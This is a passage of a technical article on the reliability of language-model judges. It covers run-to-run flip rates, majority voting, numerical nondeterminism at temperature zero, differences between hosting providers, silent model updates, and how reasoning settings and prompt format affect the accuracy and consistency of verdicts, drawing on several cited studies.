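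An average flip rate can make voting look more effective than it is. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict every time on two-thirds of items, and its usual verdict 60% of the time on the rest. A single run then gives the usual verdict 87% of the time. A majority vote over three runs raises that to only 88%, and over eleven runs to 92%, because extra votes don't change the result on the stable items and help only a little on the others.

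Yagubyan found that a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took eleven runs. On the 14 steadier items, three runs were enough for 95%. On the other 15 items, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Verdicts on these less steady items are so evenly split that the 50-run majority is uncertain. If the verdicts divide 26–24, another 50 runs could easily favour the other answer, and it would be more honest to report a near tie than to add more runs.

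Majority voting over repeated runs favors the verdict that a judge is most likely to give, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge picks the wrong answer in 60% of runs, a majority vote of eleven runs is wrong 75% of the time. Voting therefore does not remove systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers.

How much voting helps in practice thus depends on whether a judge's usual verdicts are better than its unusual ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this against human labels for whether a summary was consistent with its source. The figures are balanced accuracies, in percent:

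| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled into Qwen) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting improved all three judges by 1.2 to 2.5 points, a modest gain for three times the compute. By comparison, switching from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3 gained about 20 points.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and no loss was larger than the standard deviation across that judge's ordinary runs. The table better supports the narrower conclusion that a judge without sampling is about as accurate as one ordinary run and loses the improvement that comes from voting.

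### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero, where the provider allows it, makes verdicts steadier but not fully repeatable. When Yagubyan repeated the pairwise test ten times per item at this setting, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical variation on the provider's servers.

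The same judge can give different verdicts on the same item partly because of how computers round numbers. They store most numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

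The low-level routines that run language models, called kernels, normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given size of input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, gave exactly the same result each time. The paper shows that a common explanation for varying verdicts is mostly wrong. That explanation blames the GPU's parallel design, in which cores supposedly finish in an unpredictable order and the hardware adds up their results as they arrive.

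A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. When the batch is large, each core can calculate a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software divides each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Users can't see how many other requests are in their batch, so the result seems to them to vary at random.

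Other requests can also affect the output of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that experts can have limited capacity, so the expert that processes a token may depend on which other requests the server is handling.

These differences are tiny, but they can change the most likely token when two tokens are nearly tied, and every later token then builds on the new one. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The full 1,000-token answers came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

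When a judge outputs only a label, rounding can change the verdict only if two labels are almost exactly tied. A judge that first writes a long explanation or reasoning trace encounters many more near ties between possible next tokens, and an early change in wording may lead it to a different verdict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter a model's responses even at temperature zero, and that reasoning models are especially sensitive to these changes.

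This makes Yagubyan's explanation of the remaining flips doubtful. The standard prompt in that study asked for only a label, yet GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts varied on seven of the 29 items, with an average flip rate of about 33% on those seven. It would be surprising if so many items were tied to within a rounding error. Position bias is a likelier cause if this test, like the main one, put the answers in random order. A perfectly repeatable judge that always chose the first answer would then have a flip rate of about 50%, the rate Yagubyan found on one item. Rerunning the test with the order fixed would show whether position bias caused the flips.

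Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperature zero on GPT-4o-mini, through a commercial API, and on a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The number of distinct answers averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama. This is weak evidence about judges, because any change of wording counted as a new answer. The 9% is also puzzling. The local model handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, so it should have given one answer per prompt, or 3% to 5% of the runs.

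A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't affect the rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size remove this variation. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. But these kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a workload that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the loss of throughput as about 61.5%, but that is the increase in time, and throughput fell by 38%. The paper also reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut the overhead to about 34%.

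*LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead. The server generates tokens at normal speed, checks them in a way that doesn't depend on the batch, and rolls back any that don't match. Only requests that need repeatable output go through the check. New code can still make output depend on the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of GPU kernels written by language models, gives an example in which the batch size determines how the code splits a sum.

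These methods are most useful to teams that run an open-weight judge on their own hardware. Customers of a commercial API have to rely on the provider to adopt them.

### The same model on different hosts

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. Each company's endpoint has its own hardware, software and default settings, so the model's name doesn't fully identify the judge.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system that detects differences between endpoints from their outputs. It sends 800 short requests to an endpoint, using a fixed set of prompts, and converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. The full set of vectors is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system calculates an energy distance for each prompt:

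D = 2 × mean‖X − Y‖ − mean‖X − X′‖ − mean‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are responses in one fingerprint, and Y and Y′ are responses in the other. D is close to zero when responses differ as much within each fingerprint as between the two. The system adds up D over all prompts, then repeatedly shuffles responses between the fingerprints to see how often chance alone would produce a total that large.

In controlled tests, the system detected a switch to a new model, a newer version, different serving software or lower numerical precision at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

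Leshin and colleagues then monitored several companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while at another host, DeepInfra, almost every new fingerprint differed enough from the last baseline to count as a change. The fingerprints were also distinctive enough to identify which company had served the model. The test shows that results from DeepInfra's copy would be harder to reproduce, but not that it would be a worse judge, because a detectable difference in short responses does not necessarily mean a difference in judging.

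*The Quine Test* (2026) measures something closer to a pairwise verdict by asking models to choose between two short options, such as a rounded figure and an exact one for a headline. The same model version at two providers gave the same majority-vote answer 92.5% of the time. Some of the remaining 7.5% may be leftover sampling noise on near ties, so changing providers may affect fewer answers than that.

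Hosts also differ in ways that can stop a judge from returning a usable verdict. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that the same model could have different context limits (how much text it accepts) at different companies. A prompt with a long rubric and two long answers may fit within one host's limit but exceed another's. Some hosts also reported success when a request had failed, and returned an empty response or an error message. If an evaluation program counts these responses as missing verdicts, the hosting fault will look like a fault in the judge.

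Li and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were equally good across hosts. They also declare a conflict of interest because several of them work on AI Ping, the service that supplied the data and routes customers' requests between hosts.

Users often can't find out what a host has changed. One important setting is numerical precision, since hosts can save memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, which may alter its outputs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of seven hosts and found that only Together AI disclosed the precision of individual models. Together AI listed a 4-bit format for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while Groq served the same model at an undisclosed precision.

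Microsoft's Azure also runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply. If a judge grades responses to dangerous requests, these filters might block the items it needs to grade.

### Updates under an unchanged name

A judge can also change over time at the same host. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour but isn't publicly disclosed. The change might be to the model itself, a hidden system prompt, a safety filter or the rules that determine which model handles a request.

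Some updates are public but still easy to miss. DeepSeek repeatedly replaced the model behind the API name "deepseek-chat", with ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anyone who used that name throughout without reading the release notes would have compared scores from several judges as if they came from one. Google's Vertex AI has names that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, and Groq automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

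The obvious precaution is to use a model name that refers to one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers. All nine had versioned names, but only five documented a name that users could pin to a fixed version, and only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic's model names have referred to fixed versions even though they no longer include a date.

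Users who request a model by a pinned name still have to trust the provider to serve that version. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in its published evaluations, or that the system prompt and filters were the same. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed don't prevent a version change, because they only control sampling within a version. The host Replicate comes closest to solving this by identifying each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so a user can later check that they are calling the same one.

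Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, so their results can't show how often undisclosed changes happen. Outside monitoring can catch some of them. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at Parasail, another host, even though the model's name had stayed the same. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

Even a fixed model version is available only until its host retires it, and hosts may do so on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10. A team that still needed the model to judge new answers on the same basis as old ones could have used Bedrock for those months, after checking that it gave the same verdicts there.

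## What decides whether a judge reasons at length or answers at once?

The length of a judge's reasoning trace depends on the model, the reasoning setting, the prompt and any software between the user and the model. OpenAI says its models use between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. People who don't choose a setting get the default, which varies by model.

### Reasoning settings and their defaults

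Some models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, have no separate trace and reason in writing only when the prompt leads them to, for instance by asking for an explanation. Together AI divides the open-weight models that do produce a trace into those that always reason, hybrids with an on/off switch, and models with adjustable effort. Commercial models vary in much the same way. The table below draws on OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, as of October and November 2026.

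| Model | With no reasoning setting in the request | Can the user turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | On, high effort | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | On | No |
| Gemini 4 | On, medium level | No off setting listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | Yes |

Switching a judge from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 by changing only the model name also turns reasoning on, so any change in the verdicts could come from the new model or from the reasoning.

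The strongest current models no longer let users turn reasoning off. Researchers repeating an older "reasoning off" experiment on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra have to use the lowest effort level, which is a different condition. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the usual "disabled" value, but its "between_tools" value turns off reasoning before the answer.

Effort levels are the main control on these models. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium" and "high" to "xhigh" and "max", and each model supports only some of these. Some OpenAI models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work at the same effort level. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance: Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort, almost always reasons at high effort, and always reasons at the top two levels. The names don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning, so there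 is no reason to expect "high" on one company's model to match "high" on another's.

Anthropic writes the effort level and the thinking configuration into the text the model receives, and adds a special system prompt when thinking is active. Two runs at different effort levels therefore differ in their input as well as in how long the model reasons.

Older models often have a token budget instead. Google Cloud says that on Gemini 2.5 and earlier, the budget is an upper limit on reasoning, and that without one the model chooses how much to reason, up to 8,192 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 also takes a budget, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request contains one. Because a budget only sets a maximum, a judge with 8,000 tokens available may use 200.

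Most current models adjust how much they reason for each request. Claude may answer a simple factual question without a reasoning trace, but it writes a long one for a multistep mathematics problem. A judge can therefore reason about some items in a test set and not others, even when every request uses the same setting. Comparing the items that got a trace with those that didn't is a misleading way to estimate the value of reasoning, because the items with a trace are probably harder. The judge may do worse on them even if reasoning helps.

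### When reasoning uses up the output limit

A model's reasoning and its answer share one output limit, and the reasoning can use most of it. In a sample usage report in Anthropic's documentation, 312 of 348 output tokens were reasoning. A limit of 300 tokens would be ample for a one-word verdict, but it would have stopped that response before the answer began.

Lowering the limit doesn't make the judge reason more briefly. Google describes it as a hard cutoff that has no effect on how the model allocates its reasoning. If the model is cut off while reasoning, the user still pays for the reasoning tokens and may get an empty answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, then adjusting once the user knows how many the prompts need. A user who wants shorter reasoning should lower the effort level instead of the limit.

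Cut-off verdicts can also bias an evaluation, because they are more common on hard items. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of 80 easy items and 60% of 20 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 88%. If the limit cuts off the verdicts on a random half of the hard items and the evaluator drops those items, measured accuracy rises to 91%. If the evaluator counts them as errors, it falls to 82%.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave all 25 judges the same limit of 1,024 tokens. They argue that giving reasoning judges a higher limit than ordinary ones would mix up the effect of the limit with the difference between the judges. That concern is fair, but a single limit isn't neutral either, because it mostly affects judges that write a lot before their verdict, and 1,024 tokens is far below OpenAI's recommendation. The study didn't measure how often responses hit the limit, so we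 can't tell how much the limit contributed to unreadable output, such as the 11.2% of Qwen3 8B's responses that were unreadable on items asking which of two answers people preferred.

Bellibatlu and colleagues sort every response into a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. Separating refusals from malformed output is better than counting both as one kind of failure, because a judge that declines to assess medical texts has a different problem from one that ignores the requested format. Their software has to recognise several labels for a refusal: "refusal" from Anthropic, "content_filter" from services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" from Google. For reasoning judges, a fourth category would be useful for responses cut off by the output limit, because rerunning them with a higher limit may be enough to get a verdict.

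### The trace and the written explanation

The reasoning setting controls the trace a judge generates before its answer, and the prompt controls any explanation in the answer itself. A judge can produce both, either or neither. A reasoning model asked for one word may still generate thousands of tokens before that word. With the trace off, a judge can still reason at length in its answer.

Users of commercial models rarely see the trace itself:

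- Anthropic never returns the raw trace. On current Claude models the default is an empty field, and users can ask for a summary, which a different model writes.
- OpenAI doesn't show reasoning tokens through its API, though it reports how many there were.
- Google returns only the final output by default. Users can request summaries, but some responses have none.
- Together AI returns the trace of open-weight models in a field separate from the answer.

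An empty trace field is therefore poor evidence that the judge didn't reason. Vercel's gateway, which forwards requests to many companies' models, has an option to exclude the trace from the response while leaving reasoning on. The presence of a reasoning block doesn't prove that the judge reasoned, either. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* warns that a response may contain an empty block even when reasoning is off. The count of reasoning tokens is a better guide to whether the judge reasoned.

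Some evaluators try to recover the reasoning trace by asking the judge to include it in its answer. Anthropic warns that several Claude models, including Fable 5.2, might refuse a request for their internal reasoning. A judge is less likely to refuse a prompt that asks for a short justification referring to the rubric, but it writes that justification separately, so the text may not match the trace.

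### "Reasoning off" in a published comparison

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges and tried to run all of them without reasoning. Their configuration table shows that "without reasoning" meant many different things.

| What they set | Judges |
|---|---|
| Token budget of 0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Token budget of 128 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Effort "none" | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 |
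| Thinking "disabled" | Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 |
| "/no_think" at the end of the prompt | Qwen 3 8B |
| Nothing, because these versions reason only on request | Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Nothing | MiniMax M2.7, gpt-oss 120B, and six models with no separate trace, such as GPT-4o |

Several of these judges probably still reasoned. Google doesn't let users turn reasoning off on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 128 tokens is enough for about 100 words. The table lists no way to suppress reasoning for MiniMax M2.7 or gpt-oss 120B, and it includes the note "verbose output" for MiniMax. Tinfoil, a company that hosts gpt-oss, accepts only low, medium or high reasoning effort for the model and returns an error for "none". If the host that Norman and colleagues used had the same restriction, gpt-oss reasoned on every item.

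Differences in whether the models reasoned complicate some of the comparisons. On JudgeBench, gpt-oss 120B had a kappa of 0.687 and GPT-5.4 had 0.606, but gpt-oss 120B may have reasoned while GPT-5.4 could not. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that the cheap open-weight model is the better judge of correctness.

The position-bias results have the same problem. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built for reasoning would have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, and they concluded that a reasoning architecture does not reliably reduce position bias. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of the three with any reasoning budget, since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 ran at effort "none". They also report a position bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They treat the gap as variation within a model family, although Pro had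 a reasoning budget of 128 tokens and Flash had none.

These comparisons can't show that the reasoning budget caused the differences. Claude Opus 4.6 had no reasoning trace, yet its position bias was only 0.004 and its JudgeBench kappa of 0.875 was the highest in the study. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not hold with reasoning on. The studies in the next section change the reasoning setting while keeping the model the same.

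### How the prompt changes reasoning

When a judge model doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace, the requested answer format determines whether it reasons before giving a verdict. One instruction in *JudgeSense* reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." A judge that follows it must give its verdict in its first token. If the instruction asks for an explanation first, the verdict can depend on that explanation.

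The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it. Let x be the prompt, e the explanation and v the verdict. When the explanation comes first, the probability of a particular response is

P(e, v | x) = P(e | x) × P(v | x, e)

When the verdict comes first, it is

P(v, e | x) = P(v | x) × P(e | x, v)

When a judge gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't influence the verdict, though it may still help a person spot a mistake. The same is true of structured output if the judge fills in the fields in order and the "verdict" field comes before the "reasons" field.

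Putting the verdict first does have one advantage. If the explanation comes first, a tight output limit may cut the response off before the judge reaches a verdict.

When a judge writes a reasoning trace before its answer, the order of the verdict and explanation within the answer should matter less, because the judge may have already settled on a verdict in the trace. But a model that adjusts how much it reasons may skip the trace on items that look simple, and a verdict-first format then leaves no reasoning before the verdict.

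The format can even turn the trace off. Developers often collect verdicts through a forced tool call, in which the model must respond by filling in a form they define. On Claude models that accept forced tool calls, such as Opus 5, the response starts with the call and has no trace. A team that switches from free text to a forced tool call to make verdicts easier to read would also remove the reasoning, even with the reasoning setting unchanged. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject forced tool calls. For the models that accept them, Anthropic recommends making the call optional and explaining in the prompt when to use it.

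Prompt wording can also change how much a model reasons. Anthropic calls Claude's decision to think "promptable" and suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to encourage it, or "Answer directly without deliberating." to suppress it. For the system prompt, Anthropic offers a longer version of the first instruction that describes the task as involving multistep reasoning. It doesn't report how large these effects are, but it warns that they can depend on exact wording and advises developers to measure them on their own requests.

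When an experiment compares two judging prompts and only one describes the case as difficult, the judge may reason for longer with that prompt. An evaluator who records only the verdicts can't tell whether the description changed the judge's standard or just made it reason for longer.

### The route to the model

The setting that a user requests may not be the one that reaches the model, because gateways translate between companies' scales. For Gemini 3 models, Vercel's shared effort setting maps "low" to low and every other level to high. Someone who tested low, medium and high effort this way would be comparing only two settings and might conclude that reasoning beyond medium makes no difference. Users can avoid this by setting Google's own parameter. Hosts of open-weight models add further variation, and Li and colleagues list unsupported parameters and unstable response fields among the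 ways these hosts' interfaces can fail.

A company's website and API can also give very different results. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. The claim starts from accepted ideas about evolution and draws unsupported conclusions about ethnic groups and migration. In February 2026, they compared versions of xAI's Grok through both the website and the API.

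| Version | Mean score, API | Mean score, web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |

The web average of 5.5 comes from 15 runs, of which 13 gave 0 and the other two gave 40 and 42. With reasoning, every web answer included a rationale and none was 0. A third version on the web, Grok Expert, averaged 33.7 and also never gave 0. Reasoning was associated with lower scores through the API but higher scores on the web, so testing only one of them would have given the wrong idea of its effect on the other.

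Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgement. In one run, the model answered 40 and then added a 0. But they also report that all models, on both routes, gave sensible scores to two control claims, one well established and one long refuted. A general failure of the website would probably have affected those scores too. A filter or hidden instruction for this kind of claim seems at least as likely, but the cause is unknown.

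The gap varied by date and model. Three months earlier, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In February, GPT-5.2 averaged 20.0 and 20.6, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 and 35.7. The study used a single contested claim, so it can't show how often such gaps occur in ordinary judging. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a judging prompt developed in a chat window will produce the same verdicts through the API.

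### A small test of reasoning settings

Anyone with API access can test how these controls affect their own judge. The test could use 30 items and two framings of the judging prompt that differ in one sentence. One could describe the task as a routine check, and the other could say that the verdict will decide whether a product is released. Running every item twice under each framing at low, medium and high effort takes 360 calls. GPT-6.2 Astra may not support every level, so it's best to check the model's page first. The output limit should be at least 25,000 tokens, and the calls should be sent in random order so that a change at the provider midway doesn't affect only one setting.

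For each call, save the verdict, the full response and the fields below.

| Provider | Reasoning tokens | Sign that the limit cut off the response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "thinking_tokens" in the usage details | Stop reason "max_tokens" |
| OpenAI | Output token details in the usage report | Status "incomplete", with reason "max_output_tokens" |
| Google | "total_thought_tokens" in the usage report | Status "incomplete" |

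It helps to check the token counts before the verdicts. If medium and high effort produce about the same number of reasoning tokens, the setting may not be reaching the model, or the items may be too easy to need more. If the token limit cut off any responses, it is better to raise the limit and rerun the whole set, because rerunning only those items would leave the others under a different limit.

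The next step is to compare the verdicts at each effort level. As with swapped answers, only disagreement beyond the rerun rate counts as an effect of the added sentence. If the sentence changes the verdicts but not the number of reasoning tokens, longer reasoning is unlikely to be the explanation. If it changes both, this test can't show whether the sentence affected the verdicts directly or by changing the length of the reasoning, because the user of an adaptive model can't hold that length fixed.

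Thirty items are enough to find only large problems. Even if the added sentence changes none of the 30 verdicts at a given effort level, the true rate of change could be as high as about 10%.

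## Does reasoning before the verdict make a judge more reliable?

Reasoning makes many judges much more accurate when the verdict depends on checking something such as a calculation or code. On other items it adds little and sometimes lowers accuracy. It also seems to make verdicts more consistent when the answers swap places, though the evidence for that is thinner. Estimates of the resources it uses range from less than twice to eleven times those needed without reasoning, mainly because researchers count different things.

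### Accuracy with reasoning on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Reasoning can be switched on or off in these models, so they compared each model with itself. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders and the same prompt used whether reasoning was on or off. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points at each size, averaged over RewardBench's four categories.

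The average hides large differences between the categories. These are the accuracies of the 4B model, in percent:

| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from two categories. Someone who mostly judges easy chat answers should expect about one point.

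Jayarao and colleagues also tried to improve the 4B judge without reasoning:

| Change to the judge | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Compute compared with the plain judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 10.5 | 1.8× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 1.4× |
| Rubric | 4.9 | 1.3× |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 4.5 | 8.2× |
| Combining several runs | 0.9 | 3× |

Reasoning improved the judge the most, and it gave far more improvement for the compute it used than repeated runs or worked examples. Providing a reference answer also worked well, although the 1.4× compute figure presumably excludes what Claude used to write that answer.

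Safety is the exception. The 4B judge scored 95.3% there with a rubric and 87.7% with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety verdicts depend on a policy, and that their rubrics spell out what a correct refusal looks like. This makes sense, because a judge can't work out by reasoning which policy an evaluator has in mind. Their results contradict their claim that the rubric does better at every model size, since the 0.6B judge scored 44.0% on safety with a rubric and 48.1% with reasoning, both below the 50% expected from guessing. It also stayed below 50% on hard chat with reasoning on, so some models are too weak for reasoning to make them reliable. The main results don't include reasoning and a rubric together, which would be the obvious combination to try.

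### When reasoning is redundant or harmful

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Qwen 3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They found that reasoning brought the largest and most cost-effective gains in mathematics and coding. Gains on safety and knowledge questions were limited, and accuracy sometimes fell.

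The two papers' results are compatible, although their titles suggest a disagreement. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, reasoning added 3.5 points on safety for the 4B model and less than half a point for the two smaller models. The 10-point average gain depends on giving mathematics, code and hard chat half the weight.

Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases to see why the effect varies, and describe three patterns:

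- Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, for example by checking the intermediate steps of a solution or whether an answer contradicts itself.
- It is redundant when the better answer is apparent from the surface. On short factual questions, the two modes usually agree.
- It does harm when the judge widens the task and brings in irrelevant matters. For instance, a judge that only needs to decide which answer names the right capital might talk itself into rewarding the one with more history.

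These patterns come from selected examples, so they can't show how common each one is. They do suggest the simple check of running a sample of items with and without reasoning and reading the ones where the verdicts differ. Where the verdicts agree, reasoning has added cost without changing the result. Zhang and colleagues found that the possible gain from choosing the better mode for each item shrinks as models get larger, because larger judges are already more accurate without reasoning.

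### Consistency

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether the 4B judge's verdicts stayed the same under six changes, using 1,000 RewardBench items. One change swapped the order of the answers, one padded the worse answer, and the others added a cue, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the two. Average consistency rose from 85.3% without reasoning to 91.1% with it.

Consistency when the answers swapped places rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on the reasoning category and stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat. Accuracy followed the same pattern because the two measures are linked. Without ties, a judge that picks a different answer after the swap must be wrong in one of its two verdicts, so a judge that is right in 96% of its verdicts can flip on at most 8% of pairs. Much of the gain in consistency may just be the gain in accuracy measured another way.

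Consistency fell slightly in both chat categories when the prompt named a supposed source for an answer, although the paper describes the improvement as universal. The results also don't show how often verdicts changed when the same prompt was rerun without a cue. Both modes used sampling, so a judge whose verdicts merely varied less between runs would look more resistant to every cue.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues measure consistency without any human labels. Their test, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. Let y_ij be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the position flip rate with ties included. A consistent verdict changes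 sign when the order is reversed, so the formula is

IPI = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / 15

The second measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer is shown first. Its IPI is zero, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Reversing one preference would fix this, but each pair has two verdicts, one for each order, so TOV is 2.

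Sage has an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with all six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of hard cases. The detailed results support this only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an IPI of 25%. GPT-5-Chat, the GPT-5 version tested, had an IPI of 44%. On the easy set, their IPIs were 7% and 14%.

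Most of these flips seem to come from the order of the answers rather than from sampling, since Qwen3 4B's IPI on the hard set was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9. TOV adds less to IPI than its definition suggests, because every flipped pair needs at least one change and so already counts toward TOV. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped pairs account for at least 3.75 of its TOV of 4.08, so contradictions between different pairs contribute little.

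A judge that declared every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both measures, so Sage can't replace labels. It is still useful for screening judges, because the measures track accuracy among real ones. Across 13 models, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of between 0.79 and 0.89 between Sage scores and error rates on two labelled benchmarks. They also report a human flip rate of 33% on the hard set, but a different person judged each order. That figure therefore reflects disagreement between people, which makes the comparison with models less direct.

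Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort and found that consistency improved with effort, though they call the gain minor. A rubric helped more. When the judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to all 15 pairs, IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. These reductions are relative, so a 16.1% cut would lower a flip rate of 40% to about 34%.

They conclude that judges without a fixed rubric change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. That may be true, but IPI compares two verdicts on the same pair, so a fall in IPI is not direct evidence for it. The judge could just as well be choosing new criteria on every run.

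Dropping the written explanation from the judge's answer had mixed effects. On the easy set, 10 of the 13 judges flipped more often without it. On the hard set, seven flipped more often and six less often. Qwen3 30B's flip rate rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 47% to 35%. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the explanation and the best ones don't. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit that pattern, since it had the second-highest flip rate on the hard set and still improved from 50% to 42%. There seems to be no way to predict the effect on a given judge without testing it. The test removed only the explanation, so a model such as DeepSeek-R1 could still reason in its trace.

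### Reasoning effort and model size

The strongest current models always reason, so the practical choice is how much reasoning effort to request. The most detailed evidence comes from the previous generation of models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest) to judge recordings of AI agents carrying out long tasks on a computer. For each step, the judge had to identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing and say whether that subgoal was feasible and whether the step advanced or completed it.

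The table gives the average agreement with human labels on these four questions, with the cost of judging the whole benchmark in brackets. Agreement here means macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight. Human annotators scored 95.4.

| Effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 ($189) | 77.2 ($95) | 71.0 ($9.50) |
| Low | 78.4 ($193) | 75.6 ($98) | 70.6 ($9.70) |
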